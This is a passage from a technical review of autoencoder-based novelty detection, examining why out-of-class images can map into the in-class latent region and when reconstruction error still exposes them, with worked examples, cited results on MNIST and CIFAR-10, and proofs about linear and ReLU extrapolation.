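The bound doesn't apply to a horse that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Such a horse can have exactly the same code as a truck without increasing the training loss. The classifier results therefore apply only partly to autoencoders. An autoencoder should be much less invariant than a classifier within the known class, but its loss doesn't prevent it from giving inputs outside that class the same codes as inputs within it.

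Mundt and colleagues found that their network rejected far more unfamiliar images when it was trained to reconstruct its inputs as well as classify them, which suggests that reconstruction helps in practice. But their network learned ten classes of clothing, whereas a one-class autoencoder is trained on less varied data and has fewer differences to preserve.

### Weak responses to unfamiliar images

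The second explanation concerns the magnitude of the code. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a classifier on the ten MNIST digits and gave its last hidden layer only two units so that they could plot every feature vector. They showed it handwritten characters from the Devanagari script. These unknown characters often had shorter feature vectors than the digits, but the two groups overlapped considerably, and the classifier assigned most of the unknown characters to a digit with high probability.

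Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that open-set methods based on a classifier's scores succeed mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, and hardly detect novel features at all. In their account, a network learns detectors for patterns in its training images. A novel object contains fewer of those patterns, so fewer detectors respond.

Dietterich and Guyer found that, in a classifier trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while images of the other four classes activated about 6. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the known classes formed clusters away from the centre, and the novel classes were mostly in the centre.

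To check that the missing features belonged to the objects rather than the background, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and kept seven others as novelties. They blurred the object in each known image and recorded which features weakened. For the image that looked most novel, features that normally respond to the object and raise the class score accounted for a drop of 6.2 in that score, while all other features together accounted for 1.3. Across 857 novel images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

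Blurring also made known objects look novel. The AUROC for novel against known objects was 0.67 with intact images and fell to 0.54 when the known objects were blurred. This fits the hypothesis, because a known object that has lost its familiar features should resemble a novel one.

Latent distance detected novel classes poorly in the same study. On five random splits of CIFAR-10 into known and novel classes, the largest class score reached an average AUROC of 0.883, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.597. On a small set of ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance fell below chance, to 0.454. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to the distance weighting all features alike for every class. Codes with weak activations may also have contributed, since they can pass as typical when only large distances are flagged.

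All of these experiments used classifiers, but the effect does not seem to depend on labels. Dietterich and Guyer cite a network trained without labels to recognise different versions of the same image, and its features were also smaller for novel classes. The 2026 result in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* also concerns classifiers, and none of this work measured the codes of a one-class autoencoder.

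The hypothesis also predicts that some novel inputs should not produce weak activations. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to known ones that a network confuses them with high confidence. A car has wheels, windows and headlights, so a truck encoder should respond to it strongly and give it a code of normal size. A picture of both a truck and a horse should also get an ordinary truck code, because the truck activates all the familiar features.

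### Reverting to a constant

Weak activations lead to the centre of M only if the encoder's output for a weak signal lies there. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied what networks output in such cases. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant, which was often close to the best prediction possible without the input. They found this pattern across eight datasets, three training losses, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

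In one experiment, Kang and colleagues used a network that predicted the reward for each possible answer to a CIFAR-10 image. The reward was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the network couldn't see the image, its best prediction for each of the ten classes would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network's predictions for the classes approached −3.5.

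They traced the cause through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which training tunes to the directions in which familiar signals lie. More of an unfamiliar signal lies outside those directions, so the layer passes on less of it. If each layer shrank an unfamiliar signal to 80% of its size relative to a familiar one, 41% would remain after four layers and 11% after ten. The biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, dominate what remains.

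This result is especially relevant to Park and colleagues' system because their loss includes the term ‖z − E(G(z))‖, which trains the encoder as a regression network to recover z from the decoded image. Without seeing the image, the encoder's best guess would be zero, the centre of the cube, because z is spread evenly around it. If the encoder behaves like the networks of Kang and colleagues, out-of-class codes should move towards zero and so fall inside M. This would explain Park and colleagues' claim without invoking adversarial attacks, but nobody has tested it, and the term is only one part of their loss.

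The evidence from 2023 has limits. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the appearance of familiar classes, by rotation, noise or artistic style, and did not introduce new classes. They also report two exceptions. Adversarial images produced larger activations than ordinary ones in every layer of an MNIST classifier. In a network that estimated age from faces, blur reduced the activations, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, increased them. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, so Kang and colleagues suspect that it mistook the uneven texture for wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce strong activations if it contains a pattern the network has learned.

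A greater distance from the training data also doesn't always mean a smaller code. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a simple kind of very wide ReLU network becomes linear along any direction from the origin, so it grows without limit unless the slope is zero. In a ReLU encoder without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the code, and dimming an image of a truck to a tenth of its brightness shrinks its code to a tenth. Any comparison of code norms has to match the images' brightness and contrast first, or it may measure those instead of familiarity.

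### Small features and reconstruction error

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows that small features can affect an autoencoder in another way. Zhou's autoencoder reconstructs the feature vector that a trained classifier computes from an image, rather than the image itself. A ReLU autoencoder is linear in pieces, so for any given input x its output can be written as Γx + B, where the matrix Γ and the vector B depend on which units are active. The reconstruction error then satisfies

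‖x − (Γx + B)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

A smaller input therefore has a lower ceiling on its error. This is only an upper limit, and Γ and B may differ between two inputs, so a smaller input need not have a smaller error. In Zhou's experiments, however, the effect was severe. The classifier had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and its features for unknown images were smaller. Zhou compared the plain error with an error divided by the size of the input:

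| Unknown images | AUROC, plain error | AUROC, error divided by ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.367 | 0.986 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.801 | 0.952 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.075 | 0.981 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.805 | 0.957 |

Suppose a known input's feature vector has length 10 and an error of 1, and an unknown input's has length 3 and an error of 0.6. The unknown input has the smaller error, so it is wrongly ranked as more familiar. Dividing each error by the vector's length gives 0.1 for the known input and 0.2 for the unknown one, which corrects the order.

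In these 2022 results, the weak activations arose in the classifier that supplied the autoencoder's input. Zhou measured the size of the vectors going into the autoencoder, not the size or position of its latent codes. The results are good evidence that weak activation can distort reconstruction error when a detector works on learned features. They do not show that an encoder trained on raw pixels gives small codes to out-of-class images.

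### What the three explanations predict

The explanations disagree about several things that a designer can measure:

| | Adversarial sensitivity | Discarded differences | Weak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of out-of-class codes | No reason to be small | Similar to in-class codes | Small |
| Distance between two out-of-class codes | No clear pattern | Similar to the distance between in-class codes | Small |
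| Deeper encoder | More codes in M | Depth not needed, though it may add to the effect | Smaller codes |
| Slight noise added to an out-of-class image | Some codes leave M | Little change | Little change, unless the noise resembles a learned feature |
| Training for robustness | Fewer codes in M | As many or more | No clear prediction |

The code norm is the easiest thing to check. In the cube, in-class codes have a norm of about 5.8. If horse codes have a similar norm and lie as close to the codes of training trucks as those of new trucks do, the encoder has discarded the differences between horses and trucks. If horse codes have a norm of 1 or 2 and lie close to one another, weak activation is the better explanation. Park and colleagues' histograms could provide preliminary evidence, because weak activations would make the out-of-class histogram narrower than the in-class one. If the encoder's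 biases are large, the codes may gather around a nonzero constant, so the distance between out-of-class codes is a safer measure than the norm alone.

Park and colleagues' explanation and weak activation both predict a stronger effect in deeper encoders. Under weak activation, this is because each layer can weaken an unfamiliar signal further. Kang and colleagues support this by proving that, in a simplified class of ReLU networks, each layer passes on an ever narrower set of directions as depth and width increase. So if deep encoders place more horses in M than shallow ones do, the designer still has to look at the norms to tell the two explanations apart.

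**Noise** added in small amounts is a weak test, as explained earlier, and pure noise is even harder to interpret. A linear encoder that keeps 100 of 3,072 directions retains about √(100/3072), or 18%, of the length of a random noise image. It retains much more of a truck image, because the directions it keeps are those in which trucks vary. A small code for noise is therefore consistent with both discarded differences and weak activation.

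The evidence on how **robust training** affects invariance is mixed. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations became more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class but not the classifier's prediction. This can happen when training forces the output to stay constant within a fixed distance of each image, even if the true class changes within that distance. If encoders behave similarly, robust training would leave at least as many horses in M. However, Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training did more than any other method they tried to make metamers recognisable to people, though it did not make them fully recognisable.

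The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jacobsen looked for small changes that alter an image's meaning but that the network ignores, while Feather and colleagues asked whether inputs with matching activations look alike to people. Robust training could make such inputs look more alike while also making the network ignore more of the meaningful changes. Neither result settles what would happen with a horse and a truck, which are far apart in pixel space.

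### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be evidence of both sensitivity and invariance, depending only on the starting point. The altered photographs of Sabour and colleagues look like the source image but have almost the same features as the guide. If we start from the source, a tiny change has moved the features a long way, so the upper bound has failed. The lower bound has also failed, because the altered photograph looks completely different from the guide while its features have hardly changed. We cannot tell from such attacks which weakness, if either, brings unaltered images into M.

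The explanations based on discarded differences and weak activation also overlap. According to Kang and colleagues, an unfamiliar signal shrinks because part of it lies in directions that a layer discards. The two explanations differ only in what remains of the signal. If what remains of a horse looks like what remains of some truck, the horse's code lands among the truck codes. If little remains, the code lands near the encoder's constant. All horses then have similar codes, a form of invariance, but those codes can be far from every truck's. In the cube, a code close to the centre is typically 5.9 away from an in-class code.

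A designer can watch this happen by blending a truck gradually into a horse and encoding each step:

x_t = (1 − t) · truck + t · horse, for t from 0 to 1

If the encoder discards the difference, the code hardly moves. If it responds weakly to horses, the code moves steadily towards the constant. If it is highly sensitive, the code may follow a long, irregular path, perhaps leaving M and returning. The blended images are themselves unfamiliar, so a blend of two different trucks should serve as a comparison.

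The encoder may also map different novel inputs into M for different reasons. If it was trained on trucks, it may place cars among the truck codes because they share most of the learned features, and frogs near the centre because they share few. Averaging code size over all nine out-of-class categories would give an intermediate value and hide both effects.

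## When landing inside the region exposes a novelty

When the encoder maps an out-of-class input into the in-distribution region M, a detector based on latent distance fails. The same mapping can help a detector based on reconstruction error if the decoder turns every code in M into an in-class image, as Park and colleagues intend.

### A lower bound on the error

Let X be the set of all in-class images. The argument needs two conditions: the code E(x) lies in M, and the decoder turns every code in M into a member of X. The reconstruction is then itself an in-class image, so it can't be closer to x than the nearest in-class image is:

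‖x − G(E(x))‖ ≥ min over y in X of ‖x − y‖ = dist(x, X)

If this distance exceeds the error threshold, the detector flags x. It therefore detects out-of-class inputs that are reconstructed poorly.

The bound is the same whether the code is in M because of adversarial sensitivity, discarded differences or weak activation. It also does not depend on where in M the code lies.

Yamaç and colleagues prove a more general form, in which the error is at least the distance from x to the set of images the decoder can produce. The error equals that distance only if the decoder returns the nearest such image. They also prove that, if the decoder can produce every in-class image, all other inputs are farthest from its set of outputs when that set contains only the in-class images, because adding other images can reduce the distance but never increase it.

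Real networks meet both conditions only approximately. Suppose that every image decoded from M lies within δ of an in-class image, that the code lies a distance l(x) outside M, and that the decoder never stretches the distance between two codes by more than a factor L. The reconstruction is then within L·l(x) + δ of an in-class image, so

‖x − G(E(x))‖ ≥ dist(x, X) − δ − L·l(x)

If L is moderate, a code just outside M therefore weakens the bound only slightly. This matters because the 2020 histograms are better evidence that codes land near M than that they land inside it.

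The bound covers only out-of-class inputs. The detector also has to reconstruct in-class inputs with a smaller error than dist(x, X), or no threshold will separate the two groups.

### Three points in a plane

Let the known class consist of the points (t, t) with t between −1 and 1. The encoder averages the two coordinates, E(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder repeats the code, G(z) = (z, z). The in-class region M is the interval from −1 to 1, and the network reconstructs every in-class point perfectly. Three out-of-class points give three different results:

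| Input | Code | Latent distance | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance to the in-class set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 18 | 18 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | 99 | (100, 100) | 0 | 19,602 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The input **(3, −3)** has a code at the centre of M, so latent distance cannot identify it as novel. The decoder maps that code to an in-class point, and the resulting squared error of 18 reveals the novelty. The code's position within M has little effect on the error, because any code z in M gives a squared error of (3 − z)² + (−3 − z)² = 18 + 2z², which is at most 20.

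**(100, 100)** has a code far outside M, so latent distance flags it, but the decoder reproduces the input exactly. Denouden and colleagues drew a similar case to explain the unfamiliar digits that their networks reconstructed well. The relaxed bound gives no protection because the point is 99√2 from the in-class set and the term L·l(x) is also 99√2, since the decoder stretches distances by √2. Cutting the code off at 1, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, would raise the squared error from 0 to 19,602.

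Both scores can fail to detect (0.9, 0.5). If in-class points lay exactly on the line, any positive error would indicate a novelty, but real measurements are noisy. Suppose each coordinate of an in-class point has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 5% of in-class points then have a squared error above 0.15, so a threshold set there to accept the other 95% will also accept (0.9, 0.5). Its code is in M and the decoder works as intended, but the point is too close to the known class to be detected.

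Yamaç and colleagues found a similar pattern with real digits in 2026. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then trained a second autoencoder on the first one's codes. They recorded two errors for each image: the difference between the input and the final reconstruction, and the change that the second autoencoder made to the code. The second is not a distance to M, but it plays a similar role by testing whether a code looks like an in-class one. They set both thresholds so that together they flagged about 5% of in-class images:

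| Out-of-class digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by latent error | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The codes of the 8s lay close to those of the 5s, but image error still identified most of the 8s as novel, as it does (3, −3). The 1s were more like (100, 100), because the decoder could reproduce them but many of their codes were unusual. Most 9s were detected by neither test, perhaps because a handwritten 9 can look much like a 4 or a 7.

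Yamaç and colleagues also measured how the second autoencoder moved the codes. In 16 configurations with a training term that discourages the network from reproducing altered inputs, the median distance from an out-of-class code to the nearest in-class centre fell by between 2% and 21%. The AUROC of the image error rose in 13 of these configurations and never fell by more than 0.001. In one, the distance fell by 20% while AUROC rose from 0.711 to 0.822. Out-of-class codes can therefore move closer to in-class codes while detection by reconstruction error improves. The movement may not have caused the improvement, because the same training also changed which images the network could produce.

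### How OCGAN constrains the decoder

The autoencoder that Perera and colleagues trained on 8s failed the bound's second condition because its decoder produced 1s from some codes between those of two 8s. They argue that this problem is greater for digits with complex shapes. In their comparison, an earlier denoising autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.999 when 1 was the known digit but only 0.740 when 8 was. OCGAN reached 0.939 with 8.

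OCGAN's tanh meets the first condition for every possible input, so whether a novelty is exposed depends on the decoder. Even with the image discriminator, Perera and colleagues found that when the known digit was 9, a few random codes produced other shapes, including one that looked like a 0. They explain that training cannot sample every part of a high-dimensional cube. A shorter code would leave less space to cover, but it would also preserve less detail and so reduce detection performance.

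They therefore search for codes that the decoder handles badly:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish reconstructions of real in-class images from images decoded from random codes.
2. Start at a random code and take five small steps, each in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the decoded image is not in-class.
3. Train the decoder to produce a convincing in-class image from the code reached.

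The search starts only once the decoder produces reasonable images. In one example, it moved from a code that decoded as a 2 to one that decoded as something like a 7. Decoded 9s became more consistent after this training, and average AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.971 to 0.975.

The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) states that once OCGAN's training converges, every latent code is guaranteed to produce an in-class image. That describes an ideal equilibrium, and Perera and colleagues added the search because their trained decoder did not produce an in-class image from every code.

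Random sampling also misses the relevant codes if the encoder maps out-of-class inputs to a small part of M. Suppose weak activation gives horses codes whose 100 coordinates all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This region fills only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube. Park and colleagues trained for 500,000 iterations with 100 random codes each, or 50 million in total, so their decoder almost certainly never trained on a random code from that region. OCGAN's search is also unlikely to reach it, because it takes only a few small steps from a random code. The decoder may still produce trucks there, but the training losses are no evidence that it does. A designer can check by decoding the codes of real out-of-class images and inspecting the results.

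### The decoder and scores of the 2020 system

Park and colleagues call their system the Discriminative Compact Autoencoder, or DCAE. Its decoder expands the 100-number code into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, then enlarges it in stages to a 32 × 32 image. DCAE keeps OCGAN's image discriminator but has no separate classifier and does not search for bad codes.

The larger change is in how DCAE compares images. Park and colleagues argue that minimising only pixel differences produces blurry reconstructions. They therefore compare each in-class image x with its reconstruction x̂ = G(E(x)) at several layers of the image discriminator:

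(1/N) Σᵢ Σₗ ‖fₗ(xᵢ) − fₗ(x̂ᵢ)‖₁

Here f₀ is the image, f₁ is the output of the discriminator's first convolutional layer, f₂ to f₄ are the outputs of later blocks, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. This multi-level reconstruction loss penalises a reconstruction that has roughly the right colours but lacks the patterns the discriminator uses to recognise the class.

For detection, DCAE uses only the last of these layers, f_L. Its first score adds up the differences between the two feature vectors:

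s_c(x) = ‖f_L(x) − f_L(x̂)‖₁

The second subtracts from each feature vector its own average, then measures the angle between the results:

s_a(x) = 1 − cos( f_L(x) − m, f_L(x̂) − m̂ )

where m and m̂ are the averages of the entries of f_L(x) and f_L(x̂). The cosine of two centred vectors is their correlation, so s_a is 0 if the features rise and fall together and 2 if they do exactly the opposite.

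Suppose an image has the features (4, 0, 2). If its reconstruction has the features (3, 1, 2), then s_c = 2 and s_a = 0, because the pattern is the same but weaker. If the reconstruction instead has (1, 3, 2), then s_c = 6 and s_a = 2, because the pattern has reversed. Park and colleagues write that a low s_a also requires the two averages to be close, but subtracting the averages removes any difference between them. A reconstruction with the features (14, 10, 12) would still have s_a = 0, although s_c would be 30.

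They chose f_L because the discriminator computes its score from a weighted sum of these features. If the discriminator scores a badly decoded image below every in-class image, a flat boundary in feature space separates that image from the whole class. This applies to bad images from the system's own decoder. Whether it also applies to photographs of horses has to be tested.

The lower bound still holds for s_c, but the distance is now between features:

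s_c(x) ≥ min over y in X of ‖f_L(x) − f_L(y)‖₁

This minimum can be zero even for a horse whose pixels differ greatly from those of every truck, if the discriminator ignores the differences. Park and colleagues prove that s_c is at most a constant times the error at any earlier layer. The feature error must therefore be zero when the pixel error is zero, but the bound also allows a small feature error when the pixel error is large, so a feature score can miss novelties that pixel error would catch.

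### Results from 2019 and 2020

The published averages show near parity on MNIST and a clear difference on CIFAR-10:

| Collection | OCGAN | DCAE, s_c | DCAE, s_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9750 | 0.9720 | 0.9752 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6566 | 0.7117 | 0.7412 |

On MNIST, the two systems' best scores differ by 0.0002. To get this result, Park and colleagues reduced the weight of the re-encoding term, ‖z − E(G(z))‖, from 1 to 0.001. With a weight of 1, s_c reached only 0.9669, so this weight mattered more than the choice of system.

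On CIFAR-10, DCAE with s_a was better than OCGAN for eight of the ten known classes. The largest gains were for cars (0.531 to 0.737), horses (0.575 to 0.773) and trucks (0.554 to 0.717). The score for cats barely changed, and the score for deer fell from 0.723 to 0.701. The two systems also used different networks and prepared the images differently. Perera and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the average in-class image from every CIFAR-10 picture.

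Park and colleagues also tested DCAE on adversarial examples, with stop signs as the known class. A decoder that returns in-class images should remove the perturbation and so create an error. AUROC was 0.929 with s_c and 0.877 with s_a, compared with 0.803 for Deep SVDD. The test set contained only 20 adversarial examples, so the standard error of the best result is roughly 0.04. An adversarial stop sign is also close to the known class, which makes the lower bound small, so detecting it depends on reconstructing ordinary signs very precisely.

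### How much of the gain comes from the metric

Park and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-10 scores each trained system in three ways:

| System | Pixel error | s_c | s_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tanh, without multi-level loss or re-encoding term | 0.6323 | 0.6617 | 0.6796 |
| Without multi-level loss or re-encoding term | 0.6321 | 0.6854 | 0.7080 |
| Without re-encoding term | 0.6472 | 0.6926 | 0.7274 |
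| Full DCAE | 0.6347 | 0.7117 | 0.7412 |

In the last row, all three scores use the same encoder, codes and reconstructions, so landing in M cannot explain any difference between them. Replacing pixel error with s_a raises AUROC by 0.1065, more than DCAE's lead of 0.0846 over OCGAN. With pixel error, the full DCAE scores below OCGAN's published 0.6566, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the image preparation differed.

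The changes to training also helped, but the gains are clear only in the feature scores. From the first row to the last, s_a rises by 0.0616, while pixel error rises by 0.0024. Better training may have produced reconstructions that match the class in ways pixel error doesn't measure, or it may have improved the discriminator whose features both scores use. The ablation can't separate these effects because each system used its own discriminator for scoring.

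Comparing the first two rows comes closer to testing the effect of landing inside M, since only the version without tanh can place codes outside it. If detection were limited by whether codes land inside M, the tanh version should do at least as well, but its feature scores are lower and its pixel score is the same. Park and colleagues attribute the lower scores to worse reconstruction of the known class. None of the four systems sends out-of-class codes far from M, so the ablation cannot show how much landing inside M contributes.

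Two experiments on an already trained DCAE would help:

- **Clipping the codes.** Set every coordinate of E(x) that lies outside [−1, 1] to the nearest limit before decoding, then compute the scores again. This forces every code into M without changing any weights. If AUROC does not change, codes outside M were not a major cause of missed novelties.
- **Removing the decoder.** Score each test image by the distance from f_L(x) to the features of the nearest training image. If this works as well as s_c, the discriminator's features account for most of the performance, and the reconstruction adds little.

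### What an AUROC of 0.74 implies

If DCAE worked exactly as intended, every out-of-class image would have a larger error than every in-class image, and AUROC would be 1. An AUROC of 0.7412 means that the in-class image has the larger error in about 26% of pairs of one in-class and one out-of-class image. If the errors in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, their averages would be 0.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepted 95% of in-class images would also accept about 77% of out-of-class ones. The same calculation gives about 13% for the MNIST result of 0.975.

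At least one assumption must therefore fail often on CIFAR-10. The possibilities are that:

- out-of-class codes lie well outside M;
- the decoder produces out-of-class images from some codes in M;
- the metric places some out-of-class images very close to the known class;
- the network reconstructs many new in-class images badly.

The AUROC alone is not enough to tell which of these is responsible. The gain from s_a shows that the metric matters. There is also good reason to suspect the last possibility, because trucks vary in shape, colour, angle and background, and a network that has compressed a new truck to 100 numbers may reconstruct it as a slightly different one. The pixel error can then be as large as the difference between a horse and a truck with a similar background.

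Examining the errors of the two groups separately would narrow down the cause. If the model reconstructs horses as clear trucks but also has large errors on new trucks, the decoder is working as intended and the problem is reconstruction of the known class. If the model reconstructs horses as horses, either their codes never landed in M or landing there did not have the intended effect.

A high AUROC does not confirm the assumptions either. In *Anomaly scores for generative models*, Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) point out that a network can learn the surface of normal data only where training data lie, so nothing guarantees how reconstruction error behaves elsewhere, but they acknowledge that the score works well in experiments. For instance, the plain autoencoder of Perera and colleagues did well on MNIST even though nothing controlled its decoder's output between the training codes.

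### Replacing the novelty in later detectors

Recent detectors still expose novelties by replacing them with something normal, although many no longer use a region like M. *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) trains a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, on cells from slides without disease. At test time, the detector adds noise to a new cell image, removes it step by step, and scores the image by its average squared difference from this "pseudo-normal reconstruction". The noise hides some of the abnormal detail, and the network replaces it with detail learned from normal cells.

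Designers of such systems also choose the metric separately. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists absolute differences, squared differences and perceptual distances, which compare features from a pretrained network. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) uses only such features. It trains a second network on normal images and artificially damaged copies to convert the features of a damaged image into those of its normal version. The score for each patch of a new image is the squared distance between its features before and after this conversion.

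Replacement is often only partial. *SurvAD* (2026) measures the share S of an anomaly that remains in a diffusion model's output. If d is the difference between the anomalous input and its normal version, the visible difference between the input and the reconstruction is about

|d|(1 − S)

In the two-dimensional example, none of the deviation in (3, −3) survives, so S = 0 and all of it appears in the error. For (100, 100), S = 1 and the error is zero, however far the point is from the known class. If half the anomaly survives, the difference is halved and the squared error falls to a quarter. Measuring S requires knowing d, so the study pasted 395 artificial anomalies onto normal photographs from MVTec-AD.

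## When a novelty is reconstructed well and missed

A reconstruction score misses a novelty x when ‖x − G(E(x))‖² is below the threshold τ. Since G(E(x)) comes from the decoder, every missed novelty lies within √τ of something the decoder can produce. This can happen in three ways:

- The decoder covers more than the known class, and produces out-of-class images from some codes between or around those of the training data. OCGAN's designers saw this when an autoencoder trained on 8s produced 1s.
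- The novelty lies so close to the known class, in the chosen metric, that even a proper in-class reconstruction gives a small error.
- The network extrapolates. It continues the pattern of the training data beyond their range and reproduces inputs far from all of them, such as the point (100, 100).

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for cases where an autoencoder learns to reconstruct outliers as well as its training examples. Ideally, according to the paper, reconstruction error would rise as the probability density of the training data falls. Normalised autoencoders and memory modules are attempts to approach that ideal.

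### Mixtures of in-class inputs

If the known class has several parts, a linear network that reconstructs all of them also reconstructs inputs outside the class. Suppose in-class inputs have the form (t, 0, 0) or (0, t, 0), and a linear network reconstructs both kinds perfectly. Because the network is linear, its output for (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) is the sum of its outputs for those two inputs. It therefore also perfectly reconstructs (1, 1, 0), which is not in the class.

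Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness". The join is the smallest flat space that contains every part of the known class. In their 2026 toy example, a linear autoencoder had an average error of 0.136 on anomalies in the join and 0.143 on new in-class points, with an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code length had average errors of 1.624 on the anomalies and 0.244 on the in-class points, with an AUROC of 1. A nonlinear network can therefore learn the separate parts without the space between them, though the reconstruction loss does not require it to.

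### The proof for linear networks

Bouman and Heskes proved in 2025 that linear detectors can reconstruct inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. They built on a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp and started with principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions in which the data vary most.

Let the data have mean zero, and let the columns of the matrix V be the d retained directions. These have length 1 and are perpendicular, so VᵀV = I. The method encodes a row vector x as xV and decodes it as xVVᵀ. Now take any combination of the retained directions, a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d weights. Its reconstruction is

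aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero for every c, and nothing limits the size of c. To get far from all the training data at once, start at the edge of the projected data and move outwards. For each training point xᵢ with projection pᵢ,

‖xᵢ − a‖² = ‖xᵢ − pᵢ‖² + ‖pᵢ − a‖²

The last term grows without limit as a moves away.

A linear autoencoder trained to its global optimum behaves the same way. Its encoder is VC for some invertible matrix C, and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so the two multiply to VVᵀ again. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because they multiply into a single matrix. If the layers have bias terms, the optimal biases subtract the mean of the data before encoding and add it back after decoding.

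We can write any input as x = x̄ + u + v, where x̄ is the mean, u lies along the retained directions and v is perpendicular to them. The squared error is ‖v‖², so the score does not depend on u. Suppose a boiler's pressure and temperature normally rise together, and a detector with a one-number code has learned this. If both readings climb far above their normal range in the usual proportion, the error stays at zero, whereas a small rise in pressure alone gives a positive error.

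The proof shows that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. If a novelty differs from the mean in a random direction, a short code captures little of the difference, and the rest appears in the reconstruction error. The detector is more likely to miss novelties that vary in the same directions as the known class. Pixel values are also bounded, unlike many sensor readings, so two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart.

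Imperfect training also limits the failure. If the network reproduces 99% of a deviation along some retained direction, the remaining error is 1% of the distance, or 0.1 for an input 10 units away and 10 for an input 1,000 units away. A detector with a threshold between these errors would miss the moderately distant input and flag the extreme one.

### ReLU and sigmoid networks

For networks with ReLU units, Bouman and Heskes prove the failure only for data on a diagonal line. Let the in-class points be (t, t) with t between −1 and 1, and let

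E(x) = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1), G(z) = (z − 1, z − 1)

The bias of 1 keeps the unit active for all in-class points, and the network reconstructs them perfectly. Beyond those points, it extrapolates in only one direction. The input (50, 50) has the code 51 and is reconstructed exactly, but (−50, −50) switches the unit off, so its code is 0 and its reconstruction is (−1, −1), with a squared error of 2 × 49² = 4,802.

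Bouman and Heskes expect similar behaviour on more complex data. They argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network acts there as a single linear map plus a constant. Whether it reproduces distant inputs then depends on how well the encoder and decoder match there.

They checked this on two-dimensional datasets with 100 points per distribution, using autoencoders that compressed each point to a single number. A ReLU network trained on a single Gaussian cluster reconstructed an area well outside the data almost perfectly, with less error than in much of the area the data occupied. When the training points were scattered around a parabola, the well-reconstructed areas outside the data were even larger. With two separate clusters, the network also reconstructed some of the empty space between them.

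A sigmoid unit maps any input to a value between 0 and 1, so its output levels off. If the code in the diagonal example came from such a unit, the decoder could produce only a short segment of the line, and (50, 50) would have a large error. Bouman and Heskes found that a sigmoid network trained on one cloud did not extrapolate beyond it. With two clouds, however, the error in a band between them was lower than for many in-class points, apparently because the units that reconstructed each cloud overlapped there.

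They attribute the difference to smoothness, and group activation functions into those with a kink, like ReLU, and those that are smooth everywhere, like the sigmoid. Their own proof contradicts this, because a linear network's activation is smooth and the network still extrapolates without limit. Boundedness explains the results better. A unit that clips its output at −1 and 1 has two kinks but cannot extrapolate without limit.

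This matters for the design of Park and colleagues, who removed OCGAN's tanh and with it the bound on the codes.

### Constructed anomalies on MNIST

Bouman and Heskes then tested image autoencoders with two convolutional layers in each half and a code of only two numbers. The convolutional layers used ReLU, except for a final sigmoid that kept pixel values between 0 and 1. The map of the latent plane described earlier came from one of these networks. Bouman and Heskes used two such maps to choose the codes of their anomalies:

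| Digits in training | Code of the constructed anomaly | Its error | Lowest error on a training image | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | (−4.2, −5.2) | 0.014 | 8.47 | Shares features with the digits but resembles none |
| 0 and 1 | (0.535, −0.353) | 0.022 | 1.61 | A mixture of 0 and 1 |

No threshold that accepts even one training image would flag either anomaly. The anomaly from the network trained on 4, 5 and 7 lay outside the in-class codes, and the mixture lay where the codes of the 0s and 1s met. The failure can therefore occur both outside the region of in-class codes and between classes within it.

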